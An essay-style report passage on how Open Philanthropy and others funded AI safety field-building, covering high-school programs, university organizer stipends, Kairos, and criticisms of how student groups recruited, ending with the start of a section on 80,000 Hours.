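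In 2022 Atlas held five 11-day programs, four in Berkeley and one near Oxford, for 111 students from 18 countries. The core classes for 2023 covered reasoning, markets, mathematical modeling and integrity. The risks from artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most tasks) were an elective, alongside game theory and climate change, though Atlas promised on its website a special focus on AI that year.

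The organizers reported the first year's results in the 2023 announcement, also titled *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*. Students rated the program 9 out of 10, both right after it and some months later. The median student reported using reasoning techniques about once a week, up from once a month before the program. One organizer thought it had been fairly transformative for about 30 percent of students. The results don't include a comparison with applicants who just missed a place, and it was too early to judge any effect on careers.

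After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy kept Atlas running with $1.8 million in December 2022 and $2 million in April 2023, which brought its total funding for the program to $8.8 million. Atlas cut the scholarship to $10,000 for 2023 and closed in November 2023. In the closing letter, Vollmer gave three reasons: funders were unlikely to support growth to hundreds of students a year, the program had succeeded "to a lesser degree than I initially hoped", and several staff members had concluded from rapid progress in AI that they would do more good working on AI safety themselves.

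### Was $50,000 too much?

In February 2023 a former SPARC student whom Atlas had rejected criticized its scholarships in the forum post *Atlas Fellowship*. SPARC and ESPR already attracted olympiad medalists without paying them, and the student suspected that an unconditional $5,000 would attract as many good applicants. The student estimated the cost at $80,000 to $90,000 per fellow, including teachers and buildings. At that rate, Atlas spent about $280,000 for each of the 30 percent of fellows for whom it was transformative.

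The student had heard that many fellows had parents who could pay for college. A fellow replied with the results of Vollmer's poll. Of the 50 to 60 who answered, seven had parents paying for everything, nine had full scholarships, and 36 said that a full scholarship would help their careers or reduce their loans. The critic pointed out that fellows had a reason to say yes if they thought more money might follow. Still, the fellow who replied had a place at Cambridge and might have to turn it down because of the cost.

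Others defended the award for the freedom it gave fellows rather than for covering tuition. One fellow whose family could afford college wanted to spend a gap year at a company abroad that might not pay, and thought the scholarship made that possible. Several fellows had spent little or nothing after the first few months, since the money didn't expire.

Another defense was that a few people achieve far more than the rest, so one exceptional student could be worth ten very good ones. Students from rich families may need a bigger offer to notice a new program. This defense depends on the extra $45,000 changing who applies, and nobody in the discussion had data on that. A large prize may also attract the wrong people. One commenter thought it would filter out those willing to work on these problems for very little.

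My own reading would favor the critic on price, if only because SPARC fills its places for about a twentieth of the cost.

The post also raised a possible conflict of interest in the first grant. Open Philanthropy's communications officer replied that the employee who investigated the grant had made the disclosures its policy required, and that its decision-makers had approved the employee's continued involvement.

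### Ability, motives and influence on minors

SPARC, ESPR and Atlas all choose students mainly for ability. Atlas said explicitly that it didn't select for "value alignment", meaning agreement with the organizers' moral aims. It would be hard to test 16-year-olds' motives fairly, and with $50,000 at stake, applicants would have had good reason to fake their answers. The drawback of choosing on ability alone is that many alumni will use their ability for other aims. SPARC proudly mentions alumni who founded valuable companies, which a funder trying to prevent catastrophes may not count as a success.

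The ethical worry is that these programs could influence teenagers too strongly. A 16-year-old has little experience with which to judge what they hear during 11 days with new friends and adults they admire, and $50,000 may be more than their parents earn in a year. Students could feel obliged to choose a career their benefactors would favor, even if nobody asks them to.

Atlas's organizers said they chose instructors who would help students clarify their own values without trying to change them, and that the program aimed to develop students intellectually and entrepreneurially, not to change things like their career plans. A fellow who later worked for Atlas added that students had the money before the program began, so they were free to ignore everything in it. The application also asked for a thoughtful counterargument to an essay on AI risk.

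These replies deal fairly well with the fear that Atlas was paying teenagers to believe something, but less well with the choice of topics, which can steer students without any pressure. Open Philanthropy funded Atlas to help students "pursue highly impactful careers" and to enlarge the community working on catastrophic risks, so it did want to influence careers. Atlas's website named Open Philanthropy as its funder, and its FAQ described effective altruism as an inspiration and AI risk as an interest of the staff. A family who read all of this could have inferred the funder's aim, though the organizers' remark about career plans suggested otherwise.

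### Short timelines and the programs that remain

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that seven of the 329 respondents to the 2023 survey named ESPR and six named Atlas. Six is a lot for Atlas, which had taught its first 111 students only the summer before, although some of the six may have been instructors or staff. University groups got many more mentions, but they reach far more people, who are also closer to starting work.

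The delay before students start work is the biggest problem for this stage if powerful AI arrives soon. Someone who attends SPARC at 17 in the summer of 2026 and then takes a four-year degree will graduate in 2030 or 2031. Even Bergal concedes that short timelines weaken the case for working with high school students. By contrast, Kairos (2026), which supports university AI safety groups and runs a research program, estimates that its most promising participants now begin to contribute within five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it used to assume.

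Kairos attributes the change mostly to a stronger sense of urgency, and says that some people are dropping out of university to start sooner. Teenagers could also start sooner by skipping university, but encouraging a 17-year-old to do that is a much more serious step than encouraging a graduate to change jobs.

SPARC was still running in 2026, funded by trading firms. Another program, Non-Trivial, gives teenagers eight weeks to work on a project about a problem such as AI or biosecurity and offers $30,000 in funding for the best projects. Peter McIntyre founded it after spending five years starting new programs at 80,000 Hours. In *Non-Trivial Fellowship*, he told effective altruists that applicants needed no background in effective altruism. Open Philanthropy gave the fellowship $315,894, less than a tenth of its largest grant to ESPR.

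## Paying for university groups and their organizers

A university student may be only months away from a job, unlike the teenagers at SPARC, who are years away. People in the 2023 survey also named university groups more often than any other influence. From 2022 to 2025 Open Philanthropy funded these groups directly, and for most of that time it also paid the students who ran them.

### What a group does in a term

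The Harvard AI Safety Team started in spring 2022 with about 15 students, nearly all of them seriously considering careers in AI safety. They met on Mondays from 5:30 to 7:30, with dinner. For about half of each meeting they read the same material in silence, and then discussed it. *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team* (2022) recommends this format because everyone has done the reading without having to prepare before the meeting. Safety researchers also gave guest lectures, which the organizers valued largely for showing newer members that such people really exist.

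By autumn the group was working with a sister group at MIT. More than 230 people applied for their introductory course, and about 130 enrolled in 13 weekly reading groups. According to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022), about 60 were still attending toward the end of the term. The reading groups at MIT lost more people, perhaps because they started late and had no office. The syllabus didn't help either, because it left recent work on interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, until weeks seven and eight. Many participants liked that work best, but many others had already left by then.

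The course also helped the organizers find the most interested and technically skilled students, whom they introduced to professional researchers. They ran two retreats for 85 people in all, including guests from Redwood, OpenAI, Anthropic and Open Philanthropy, and several students at each retreat said they had become significantly more likely to choose a career in the field. A program that paired 20 students with research mentors went less well. It started in late October, and most of the students did little research.

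All this took more than a dozen organizers, who each worked over 10 hours a week. The Harvard group also had an office. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Harvard AI Safety Office* lists a $250,000 grant from Open Philanthropy in August 2022 to rent and refurbish a temporary office for a year.

Groups still work in much the same way. At Georgia Tech in 2025–26, about half the participants in the technical course and 85 percent of those in the policy course stayed to the end. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative (2026) found that people often skipped the assigned reading, and it is considering moving the reading into the meetings, as Harvard's group did four years earlier. Harvard's organizers wanted to reach the technical material sooner, but Georgia Tech's plan to spend less time on technical papers and more on why the problem matters.

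More than 15 members of the Georgia Tech group have gone on to paid fellowships or full-time jobs since its previous update. Its organizers think one-to-one conversations are probably the tool groups neglect most, and its leaders have about four a week with newcomers. They had much less success with self-study cohorts in which members got help only if they asked. Of about 40 participants, two still work with the group.

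### The University Group Organizer Fellowship

Until 2022, the Centre for Effective Altruism paid organizers at selected universities. When it stopped, *CEA is discontinuing its focus university programming* directed them to two new fellowships at Open Philanthropy. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) also gave up most of its university grants and referred organizers to Open Philanthropy. This made Open Philanthropy the main place for organizers to seek pay.

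Bergal and Zabel described the larger program, the University Group Organizer Fellowship, in August 2022. It paid for organizers' time and group expenses at any university in the world, for groups focused on effective altruism, longtermism, rationality, forecasting or AI safety. Applicants described their group and the hours they wanted to work. Those who passed a first screen might then answer more questions in writing or on video, or have an interview.

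On a later version of the program page, Open Philanthropy gave these typical US rates:

| Recipient | Typical funding |
|---|---|
| Undergraduate, part-time | $21–27 an hour |
| Other part-time organizer | $25–32 an hour |
| Full-time organizer | from $5,500–7,000 a month, plus $10,000 a year for health insurance |
| Group expenses | $2,000–40,000 a year |

Most recipients were students working 15 hours a week or less. They could spend a tenth of their paid time learning about their group's subject. Open Philanthropy usually paid recipients a lump sum based on expected hours and did not employ them, so it relied heavily on choosing the right people.

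Bergal looked above all for organizers who were open-minded and cared about what is true, and who understood the group's subject well or at least knew where their understanding was weak. The other main criteria were caring about the group and having enough social skill not to put people off badly. Ambition, friendliness and good strategic judgment were only nice to have.

She ranked ambition lower because an energetic organizer with a poor grasp of the subject misrepresents it to more students than a passive one would. When a reader asked whether she would rather make organizers more ambitious or more truth-seeking, she chose truth-seeking by a wide margin, partly because effective altruism groups had just been through a big push toward ambition. She also preferred a small core of members who discuss the subject a lot to a group that is always recruiting.

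Bergal relaxed these standards for people who worked behind the scenes and for those whose fellow organizers met the standards and wanted them on the team. She was also more lenient at universities far from any existing community, where a better organizer was unlikely to appear within a few years.

By the time of the announcement, the team had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organizers it had evaluated, or 60 percent. That is a high rate for a funder that wanted high standards, although people who apply to run such a group probably already know something about the subject. Bergal accepted that the bar might be too high, since weak organizers might do less harm than she feared, or that it might already be too low.

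### Why the funder wanted AI safety groups

Most people working on long-term risks had come to them through effective altruism's philosophy, and Zabel suspected that this had skewed their ideas about recruiting. If they had first encountered the evidence that AI might soon become dangerous, she thought, they would probably have talked to the relevant students directly about AI instead of teaching them a moral philosophy first. She pointed out that most people already think human extinction would be terrible, and that a huge number of films and novels are about preventing it.

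She also thought groups were strongest when their organizers knew and cared about the subject, and not everyone who cares about AI cares about effective altruism. Another consideration was that a well-paid organizer may look odd in effective altruism, which people associate with cost-effectiveness and helping the global poor. They associate AI safety with the tech industry, where high pay is normal.

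Harvard's experience only partly supports her. In autumn 2022 the organizers advertised alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, mainly as an interesting technical problem, and got 230 applicants. But before the first 15 members joined, organizers had spent a semester handing out *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, and running reading groups on the subject. *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team* credits that earlier outreach with a big part of the group's success.

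### The Century Fellowship

The second fellowship offered a few people much more money for longer. According to Open Philanthropy's *The Century Fellowship*, fellows received at least $100,000 a year for two years, another $10,000 a year for personal development, and seed funding for a new organization with up to five full-time collaborators. Fellows who supported student groups automatically got another $100,000 a year for the groups' expenses. Open Philanthropy judged applicants more on their ability and commitment than on their plans, which it expected to change a lot. Zabel hoped the fellowship would help make community building a career that talented people would choose over more prestigious and secure ones.

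Open Philanthropy's *Century Fellowship 2022 Cohort* lists eight fellows and a total of $1,889,027 over two years. The Atlas Fellowship paid for one of them, its co-founder Ashley Lin, so the other seven received an average of about $270,000. Julia Karbing started AI Safety Hub, which worked to build the AI safety movement. Joshua Clymer took leave from a math degree at Columbia to do safety research, and Hjalmar Wijk went to METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

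Kuhan Jeyapragasan, another fellow, helped organize the Harvard and MIT retreats. Open Philanthropy separately gave him $250,000 to travel among effective altruism groups at American universities, cover their expenses and pay their organizers.

The fellowship stopped taking applications in September 2023. Open Philanthropy had concluded that grants for shorter periods or for specific activities made more sense in almost all cases.

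### Was $35 an hour worth it?

Zabel defended higher pay by considering a raise from $20 to $35 an hour for an organizer. She supposed that it would make a university five percentage points more likely to have a very strong group instead of a median one, which might have less than half as many strong members. In that case, she was fairly confident that the raise would be worth the money, leaving aside the other risks. She didn't publish her underlying estimates, which included sensitive judgments about the value of different kinds of work.

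The claim depends on how many extra strong members the raise produces for its cost. The numbers in this example are invented. If three organizers each work 10 hours a week for 30 weeks, they work 900 hours in total, and the raise of $15 an hour costs $13,500 a year. If a very strong group produces six strong members a year and a median group produces three, five percent of the difference is 0.15 extra members a year, so each extra member costs $90,000.

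| Assumptions (all invented) | Cost of raise | Extra strong members | Cost per extra member |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $13,500 | 0.15 | $90,000 |
| The chance rises by one point, not five | $13,500 | 0.03 | $450,000 |
| Twelve organizers, with the same results | $54,000 | 0.15 | $360,000 |
| Very strong groups produce 20 members and median groups 5 | $13,500 | 0.75 | $18,000 |
| Only a third of the extra members enter the field because of the group | $13,500 | 0.05 | $270,000 |

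Advisers to the 2020 survey used a $150,000 donation as a yardstick. The first and fourth rows meet that rough standard and the others don't. But $150,000 was a minimum, and a funder that values some recruits at several million dollars could accept every row in the table.

The weakest assumption is the five points. Every organizer gets the raise, but it changes how strong the group is in only about one case in 20. Zabel's evidence was that some groups were much more successful than others, even at top universities. This may show that good organizers matter, but it doesn't show that another $15 an hour attracts them. She had also heard many anecdotes about promising people put off by low pay. She called the higher pay an experiment worth trying for a few years.

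Zabel worried that the pay would attract people motivated by money. She didn't mind this in principle, writing that "we're funding work, not feelings", but a group's results are hard to measure and her team had little time to check them. An organizer who didn't share the group's aims might leave abruptly for a better offer, or gradually start using the group for something else. The pay might also look frivolous to outsiders, but she generally preferred to explain unusual decisions rather than avoid them for fear of disapproval.

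She had no good answer to the risk that groups would get too little support. The program offered money but no mentoring or retreats, and her team had set aside less staff time for groups than the Centre for Effective Altruism had. She expected some decisions to be slow and some early mistakes to be serious.

### Ending undergraduate pay

Between 2022 and April 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended about $5.9 million for the organizer fellowship. The money went to groups in more than a hundred places, including Harvard and Lupane State University in Zimbabwe. The total is only about a quarter more than Open Philanthropy's largest single grant to ESPR.

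In late 2024 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, announced two changes for 2025. Effective altruism groups would go back to the Centre for Effective Altruism for funding, and undergraduates could no longer apply for stipends to run a group of any kind. AI safety groups could still get funding for expenses, and graduate students and full-time non-student organizers could still be paid for their time. The team said it thought as highly of student groups as before. It was moving small grants elsewhere when it could, and the Centre already mentored many of the effective altruism organizers.

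The team found the decision about stipends difficult. In its surveys, organizers reported that the money had meaningfully increased their motivation, effectiveness and hours, and a few said they couldn't have organized without it. But they also said that other students often viewed the pay mildly or moderately negatively, and some were reluctant to mention it. Student groups in other fields rarely pay undergraduates. The team decided that organizers, who already had to explain many unconventional ideas, shouldn't have to defend their pay as well. In 2022 Zabel had leaned toward giving appearances less weight.

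Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind LessWrong, thought this was a mistake. He argued in the comments that if stipends were cost-effective, cutting them to look frugal would waste money, because the funder would have to spend more elsewhere to do the same good. He added that organizers would have to explain why a club devoted to cost-effectiveness had given up something cost-effective because people found it weird. Another commenter replied that a group exists mainly to attract people, so pay that puts students off is less cost-effective than it seems from the extra hours organizers work.

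The reply is right in principle, but nobody estimated how many students the stipends had driven away. A third commenter pointed out that students with family money can organize for free while others need a paid job, and suggested keeping stipends for those in financial need. Open Philanthropy's *University group funding* (2025) includes no such exception. It also gives the usual range for expenses as $2,000 to $10,000 a year, down from an upper end of $40,000.

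### Kairos and the Pathfinder Fellowship

In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed the rest of the program and passed most AI safety groups to Kairos, which had started a year earlier. Open Philanthropy thought organizers needed more active support than it had been able to give them. Good Ventures lists an earlier grant of $886,285 to Kairos to provide such groups with advising, workshops and mentoring.

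Kairos combined the money and the mentoring in the Pathfinder Fellowship. Each group gets $500 first, then a budget that its organizers draw up with a mentor's help. Groups without a legal entity spend the money through a card with a limit, so it doesn't pass through organizers' bank accounts and their taxes are simpler. Only selected graduate students can get a stipend. Experienced organizers who don't need a mentor can apply for just the money through Pathfinder Support Grants. Kairos said funding levels would stay about the same.

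The mentors are experienced organizers. Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship* asks them to hold three weekly hour-long calls and then keep in touch about once a month. It pays them $100 for the first three calls and $300 for continuing through the semester. An undergraduate working 10 hours a week at the old rates would have earned about as much in two weeks.

In autumn 2025 Kairos had 65 Pathfinder fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries. By 2026 the program was supporting more than 100 organizers a semester, up from 15 at the start. Coefficient Giving then gave Kairos $50 million over two years for all of its programs, including research mentoring and workshops. Even one-eighth of that grant, $6.25 million, would exceed what the organizer fellowship had spent by April 2024. The grant is part of a much broader increase in funding. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety,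 security and field-building in 2024 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

With the new money, Kairos is hiring a team to work only on student groups. It wants to fund regional organizers who each serve several groups, and to start more groups at top universities. It has identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after going through one of its programs. An AI agent searched for former participants' current jobs, and staff checked the results. Kairos believes it deserves most of the credit for a large fraction of the 80, but it doesn't separate student organizers from the hundreds of people in its research program, so the figure is weak evidence of Pathfinder's effect. One reader warned that Kairos was expanding into too many areas and probably overestimated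 how clear success would be in each.

Many universities still have no group to fund. In July 2026, the AI Safety Seeding Initiative's *Help us launch AI safety university groups* counted groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. Kairos funds the initiative to find students who could start groups and to help them apply to Pathfinder. The initiative's organizers say the main deterrents for founders are the fear of becoming "the AI safety person" on campus and the time that organizing takes. Undergraduate stipends used to pay for some of that time. The initiative now offers to do some of the organizing for especially promising groups, or to find volunteers from other groups to do it.

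## Complaints about how student groups recruited

Students who fear becoming "the AI safety person" on campus have some reason to worry, because former organizers, journalists and classmates have accused groups in this field of recruiting too hard since 2022, and some students call effective altruism a cult. Most of the complaints began in effective altruism groups, which Open Philanthropy also funded and which many AI safety groups grew out of. Most also apply to groups that are openly about AI, though a few don't.

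Nobody has systematic data on the people whom these groups put off. The evidence is mostly testimony from organizers who developed doubts, and they aren't typical of people who came once and never returned. The closest thing to a count comes from a fair for new students at Cambridge, where organizers overheard about ten groups of three call effective altruism a cult after walking away from its table. Perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 people came through, so that is 1 to 2 percent, but the organizers can't have heard most of the conversations.

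### Courses with one right answer

*University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023) contains the fullest complaint about teaching. Dave Banerjee wrote it just after resigning as president of Columbia University's effective altruism group. In his account of the group's eight-week introductory course, which he admits is exaggerated, students hear about good charities and animals, then about human extinction and longtermism, and by week six they learn that AI will kill everyone. In week seven the facilitator asks what they think and lectures anyone who objects. Banerjee argues that students who liked the early weeks but not the later ones tend to leave, so the group grows more uniform each year.

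He also says that at the end of one course he asked five participants to name the world's most pressing problem. One said climate change, two said global health, and two said AI safety, though neither of the last two had any background in AI. He pushed them to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and didn't follow up with the others.

Readers objected that two out of five students is weak evidence of groupthink, and that students who worry about the climate aren't expected to have a degree in climate science. An organizer at the University of Waterloo in Canada thought Banerjee was really describing Columbia. The Waterloo group ran no introductory course, paid nobody and worked on projects such as a cheap air purifier. These are fair points about what the students believed, but they don't justify giving all the follow-up to the two who had reached the favored answer.

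Some commenters on *University EA Groups Need Fixing* recognized the pattern. A former organizer at another university felt certain they could get money from the Centre for Effective Altruism by falsely saying they prioritized AI safety or existential risk. Another commenter had met a newcomer who said they "should" put AI safety first, but whose real priority was mental health. But several people said senior figures had pressed them hard to justify their worries about AI. One suggested that it was mostly student leaders who let weak reasoning pass.

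A critic in an earlier forum debate said a friend had questioned a course's basic arguments in the first session, at the organizers' invitation. The organizers thanked him, gave no answer that satisfied him, and built the later sessions on the claims he had disputed.

An effective altruism group offers to help its members work out how to do the most good, so it breaks a promise if it steers them to one answer. An AI safety group doesn't offer this, and its name already suggests much of the conclusion, but it can still teach badly. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a forum post from August 2023, gives the example of quoting researchers' estimates of the likelihood of an AI catastrophe without mentioning how widely experts disagree. Participants may also skim the reading, defer to the facilitator and accept a conclusion without being able to explain the argument for it.

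The post recommends having someone summarize the argument at the start of each discussion, inviting disagreement, and not making persuasion the goal. It also raises the possibility that people can do useful work without understanding for themselves why AI safety matters. That seems plausible for someone running experiments on a senior researcher's project, but much less plausible for someone choosing which experiments to run.

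### Counting converts and choosing favorites

Banerjee once ran a retreat for newcomers from four universities. The mood was good, but he felt afterward that he had failed because he hadn't convinced anyone to take effective altruism seriously, even though he knew that wasn't supposed to be the goal. An organizer quoted in the 2022 debate said more openly that they would "kind of want to" make whatever series of moves turned a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher.

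Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, replied to Banerjee that he too had felt social pressure to hold certain beliefs. He thought local groups made this pressure worse because organizers can easily count new AI safety researchers but can hardly count people who have thought deeply and reached their own conclusions.

The head of the university groups team at the Centre for Effective Altruism responded that her team interviews organizers and presents them with counterarguments. She said the team most often refused support because applicants agreed with the ideas without understanding them. This screening should keep out some bad teachers, but it does less to change what organizers get praised for once they have the job.

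AI safety groups have the same difficulty, perhaps more so, since their purpose is to get people into a field. Kairos' count of about 80 former participants in full-time safety jobs is a measure of this kind. A funder has to count something, and jobs are a reasonable thing to count. But a 20-year-old organizer who adopts the funder's measure may start to see other students as possible additions to the total.

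Some critics object to sorting students by how promising they seem. The best-known press account is Nitasha Tiku's for the Washington Post, which the Anchorage Daily News reprinted as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). Tiku describes a blog post in which Gabriel Mukobi announced Stanford's AI safety group with a drawing of a tree. The soil represented a broad group of students, and Mukobi planned to "funnel" the most promising up through the trunk. He also planned to avoid approaching "unaligned AI professors", which would have kept students away from some of the people best able to challenge the group's views.

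Elsewhere, students found out that effective altruism organizers had recorded details of their conversations in a contacts database without asking. A student who thought they were having a friendly chat may reasonably feel tricked, even though companies keep similar records on customers.

Organizers of AI safety groups have discussed selection fairly openly. *AI Safety University Organizing* (2024) collects the views of organizers from 13 groups, about 15 of whom voted on a list of proposals at a workshop. Some of them bear directly on these complaints:

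| Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Mention existential or catastrophic risk explicitly in advertising | 9 | 0.5 |
| Be as truthful as possible in outreach, including being somewhat "doomy" | 3.5 | 8 |
| Accept fewer than about half of applicants to introductory courses | 9 | 2 |
| Select for talent over motivation | 3 | 9 |
| Do the reading during sessions | 9 | 2 |
| Co-host socials or coworking with the effective altruism club | 3.5 | 9 |

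The eight votes against being as truthful as possible may be less damning than they look on their own, because the proposal combined honesty with gloom. An organizer could reject the gloom and still intend to answer every question honestly. The organizers all agreed that groups should have selective membership, hold members-only events and remove inactive members.

Selection is also normal at a university. Glenn Matlin, a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, recruits undergraduate researchers from its AI safety group and told Georgia Tech that he considers it "like a third lab". Few people would object to a researcher choosing the students who seem best at research. Choosing students because they agree with the organizers is more worrying, and the preference for motivation over talent could lead to that, because the students most motivated to reduce a danger are usually those who already believe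 in it.

### Free food, books and trips

Stanford's group offered free boba tea to anyone who came to a 30-minute introduction, a fairly harmless incentive. In a more striking case at Columbia, Banerjee was on an expenses-paid trip to San Francisco for a conference and a retreat three months after joining the effective altruism group.

Critics complained that free things reward people for saying they agree, and that some will come to believe what they say. A student who started the 2022 debate had heard people discuss, perhaps as a joke, pretending to be effective altruists for the travel. The student also knew organizers who doubted longtermism but went along with it because that was where the funding went. The founder of the University of Illinois group writes in *Big EA and its infinite money printer* that reassuring members about the funding had become one of the founder's main activities.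 Organizers' pay drew similar objections, and one commenter on Banerjee's post thought it could slowly change organizers' own beliefs, since people dislike promoting a view they don't hold.

Harvard's effective altruism group asked people who had gone on its spring retreat to rate how uncomfortable the spending made them, from 1 to 10. Eighteen people responded. The median was 3, and one person answered 9 but may have misread the scale. All 18 had accepted the free trip, so the survey missed any students who stayed home because it seemed extravagant. Some effective altruists instead found frugality off-putting, because a group that believed the world was in danger but wouldn't pay for a retreat didn't seem serious to them.

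Open Philanthropy disputed the impression of lavishness. Tiku had reported that it spent nearly half a billion dollars on a talent pipeline and that student leaders could get as much as $80,000 a year. Its employee Aaron Gertler replied in the comments on Lizka's forum post, *Washington Post article about EA university groups* (2023). He said the half billion was an accurate total for its AI spending over eight years, if work on effective altruism and existential risk counts as partly about AI, and that under 5 percent had gone to student activities. That makes less than $25 million. The $80,000 was for someone working full-time in an expensive city. He gave one American group's budget as typical:

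- about $2,800 for food at events
- about $1,500 for books and other reading
- about $200 for digital services
- about $3,000 for an annual retreat

Other organizations paid for conferences and workshops, so a student's experience could be much more lavish than a group could provide on its own budget of $7,500 a year, which would cover few flights to California.

Free books also caused trouble, because students compared them to free Bibles. An organizer in Boston suggested lending books instead, which is cheaper and implies the reader will finish with the book and return it. Stanford's group stopped giving away Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2023, after an old racist message of his came to light.

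Companies also use gifts to recruit on campus. OpenAI's *Student Collective* gives undergraduates funding, tools and training to run workshops on its products. OpenAI's name is on the program, so students who attend a workshop can easily guess who is paying and why.

### Careers, friendships and a few famous universities

Crystal Lin, a former co-president of the University of Toronto's effective altruism club, found it hard to present the ideas without telling students that they should choose careers that fit them. The Centre for Effective Altruism had given the club money and mentors, and Lin found the mentors "proselytize-y". Lin quit, and told 34th Street Magazine, "I didn't enjoy how instrumental I felt" (*Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, 2026).

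The same article, in a student magazine at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that Penn's club had shut down by 2024 because its organizers had all graduated or taken leave "to do AI safety". Hazem Hassan, who revived it, had planned to become an entrepreneur and give money away. He began considering AI safety after reading a study in which even skeptical forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 7.6 percent. Penn had no active club to push him, so the arguments can evidently persuade people without one. Still, when he asked for advice on the forum, someone praised the club as a way to create "value-aligned, high-agency kids".

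None of these former organizers describes a student who left a degree because a group pushed them to. That would be the most serious form of the complaint, and it applies to AI safety groups at least as much as to effective altruism groups, because believing that little time remains makes finishing a degree seem hard to justify.

Disagreeing is harder when a student's friends, housemates and future employers all belong to the same movement. The former organizer who refused to lie for a grant ended up estranged from the club and missed the people in it. Banerjee thought it was a bad sign if members feared losing friends when they no longer seemed impactful, though he expected to keep his own. 34th Street Magazine mentions a young alignment researcher who lives in an "AI safety group house". It also cites a 2023 TIME article with seven accounts of sexual harassment, coercion and assault in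 effective altruism. Brian Berkey, a Wharton professor who studies the movement, replied that it had often failed to condemn such behavior but that the problem wasn't unique to it. These reports are serious, but they concern the wider movement and give little idea of how often housing, work and friendship overlap in student groups.

The concentration on elite universities is much better documented, and the funder's own survey is the best evidence for it. A Harvard student quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?* (2023) described the movement as "seeping into everything" on campus. Funders can answer that they went where earlier recruits had come from, but this reasoning is partly circular, since the groups that got early support had the best chance of producing those recruits. Kairos' plan for more groups at top universities extends the problem to AI safety.

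Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who helped teach a class there on human extinction, worried that students were learning about AI risk from online forums where, he told Tiku, "the academic world is being cut out". By then, Stanford's computer science department was planning a regular class on alignment, to be taught by a postdoctoral fellow.

### What would make a retreat fair?

Suppose a group takes 20 students to a house in the country for a weekend and pays for everything, hoping that some of them will go into AI safety. The organizers can fairly hope for that and argue for it with reasons the students can check. Persuasion becomes manipulation when it relies on things that would work just as well for a false conclusion, such as tiredness, flattery or not wanting to disappoint the people who paid.

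An invitation should say who is paying and what they want. Mukobi's email to Stanford students about an AI safety seminar warned of human extinction but, as Tiku noted, didn't mention effective altruism or longtermism. Whether this misled anyone depends on what the seminar taught. If the argument is that AI might kill people alive now, students can judge it without hearing about longtermism. But if a weekend program will also recruit for effective altruism, students should know that before they go.

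Disclosure wouldn't have helped Banerjee much, because he knew he was applying for a retreat for longtermist community builders. After each conversation there, he reminded himself not to change his mind too much. But almost everyone told him that AI safety mattered most, and he knew too little to argue and had no time to read the other side. He came home convinced, and it took him several months and some rereading of critics to reverse that. When people have learned a view from one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached it independently, but this is hard to remember in conversation.

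A fairer retreat would leave free time for reading, invite a researcher who thinks the danger is small, and never ask students to declare their position. A commenter who had worked with CFAR said the organization deliberately created the same intense atmosphere at its workshops, but only to teach ways of thinking. The commenter was alarmed to hear of groups using it to promote a cause.

Students also need to be able to leave easily. Someone who rejects the ideas partway through a retreat should get a ride home and still be welcome at the group's next meeting. Organizers could also wait a few weeks before suggesting applications, so that students decide while they are back among their usual friends. The Centre for Effective Altruism's university groups lead rejected Banerjee's claim that retreats work by disabling people's defenses. She said retreats give students rare time to think and introduce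 them to people who have acted on these ideas, but she agreed that everyone needs other communities to go back to. Banerjee's own retreat converted nobody, so students can resist the format.

Retreats still take place. In *We want to run AI safety events for you!* (2026), andrewxcai, Sefika and colleagues list a 50-person effective altruism retreat that autumn among the events they have run.

### What organizers and funders changed

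MacAskill's main suggestion was that AI safety should have its own movement, so that effective altruism could again be a question with several possible answers. This was already happening on campuses. In 2022, *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team* distinguished the group from Harvard's existing effective altruism outreach, and two years later there were about 70 AI safety groups. But the separation is incomplete. The founders of the University of British Columbia group, who wrote *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, looked for their leadership team partly in the effective altruism club.

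Many AI safety groups are now more open about their purpose. The Virginia AI Security Initiative, a student group at the University of Virginia, says on its home page that it is dedicated to mitigating the risks of advanced AI, and offers dinner at its first meeting. The organizers of the 13 groups also wanted more contact with professors, the reverse of Mukobi's early plan. But an organizer in Buenos Aires told them that the group there had at first played down catastrophic risks and introduced them gradually through the course. A physics professor who had joined to learn about reducing bias in her research found that the subject was much bigger than she expected.

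The Centre for Effective Altruism began requiring organizers to ask for stipends and held back part of the money until the end of the semester. A member of the team revising its standard introductory course promised to consider adding more on deference and groupthink, along with survey data on what effective altruists prioritize. But she suspected that most of the trouble came from how people treat each other, which a syllabus can't fix.

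Open Philanthropy's largest change was to stop paying undergraduates, mainly because of how other students saw the pay. It also handed groups over to organizations that could mentor them. Neither step changes what counts as success for a group. A group could ask every student at the end of a course for the best argument against the group's position, and treat a poor answer as a failure of the teaching. One commenter on Banerjee's post had asked several people who had built careers on longtermism a similar question about it, and none had much of an answer.

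## Paying for career advice: 80,000 Hours and its turn to advanced AI

Catherine found 80,000 Hours online before there was a student group to join. Unlike a student group, which recruits on one campus, 80,000 Hours gives free career advice to anyone who reads English. Its name is the rough number of hours in a working life. Open Philanthropy has funded it since 2017 and provides most of its income. For most of that time it covered a range of problems, from pandemics to factory farming, but since March 2025 nearly all its new work has been about advanced AI.

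### From reader to job candidate

Most people start with one of 80,000 Hours' articles, podcast interviews or videos. 80,000 Hours (2025) reported 6.6 million visits to its website in 2024, and its newsletter had about 560,000 subscribers by the end of that year.

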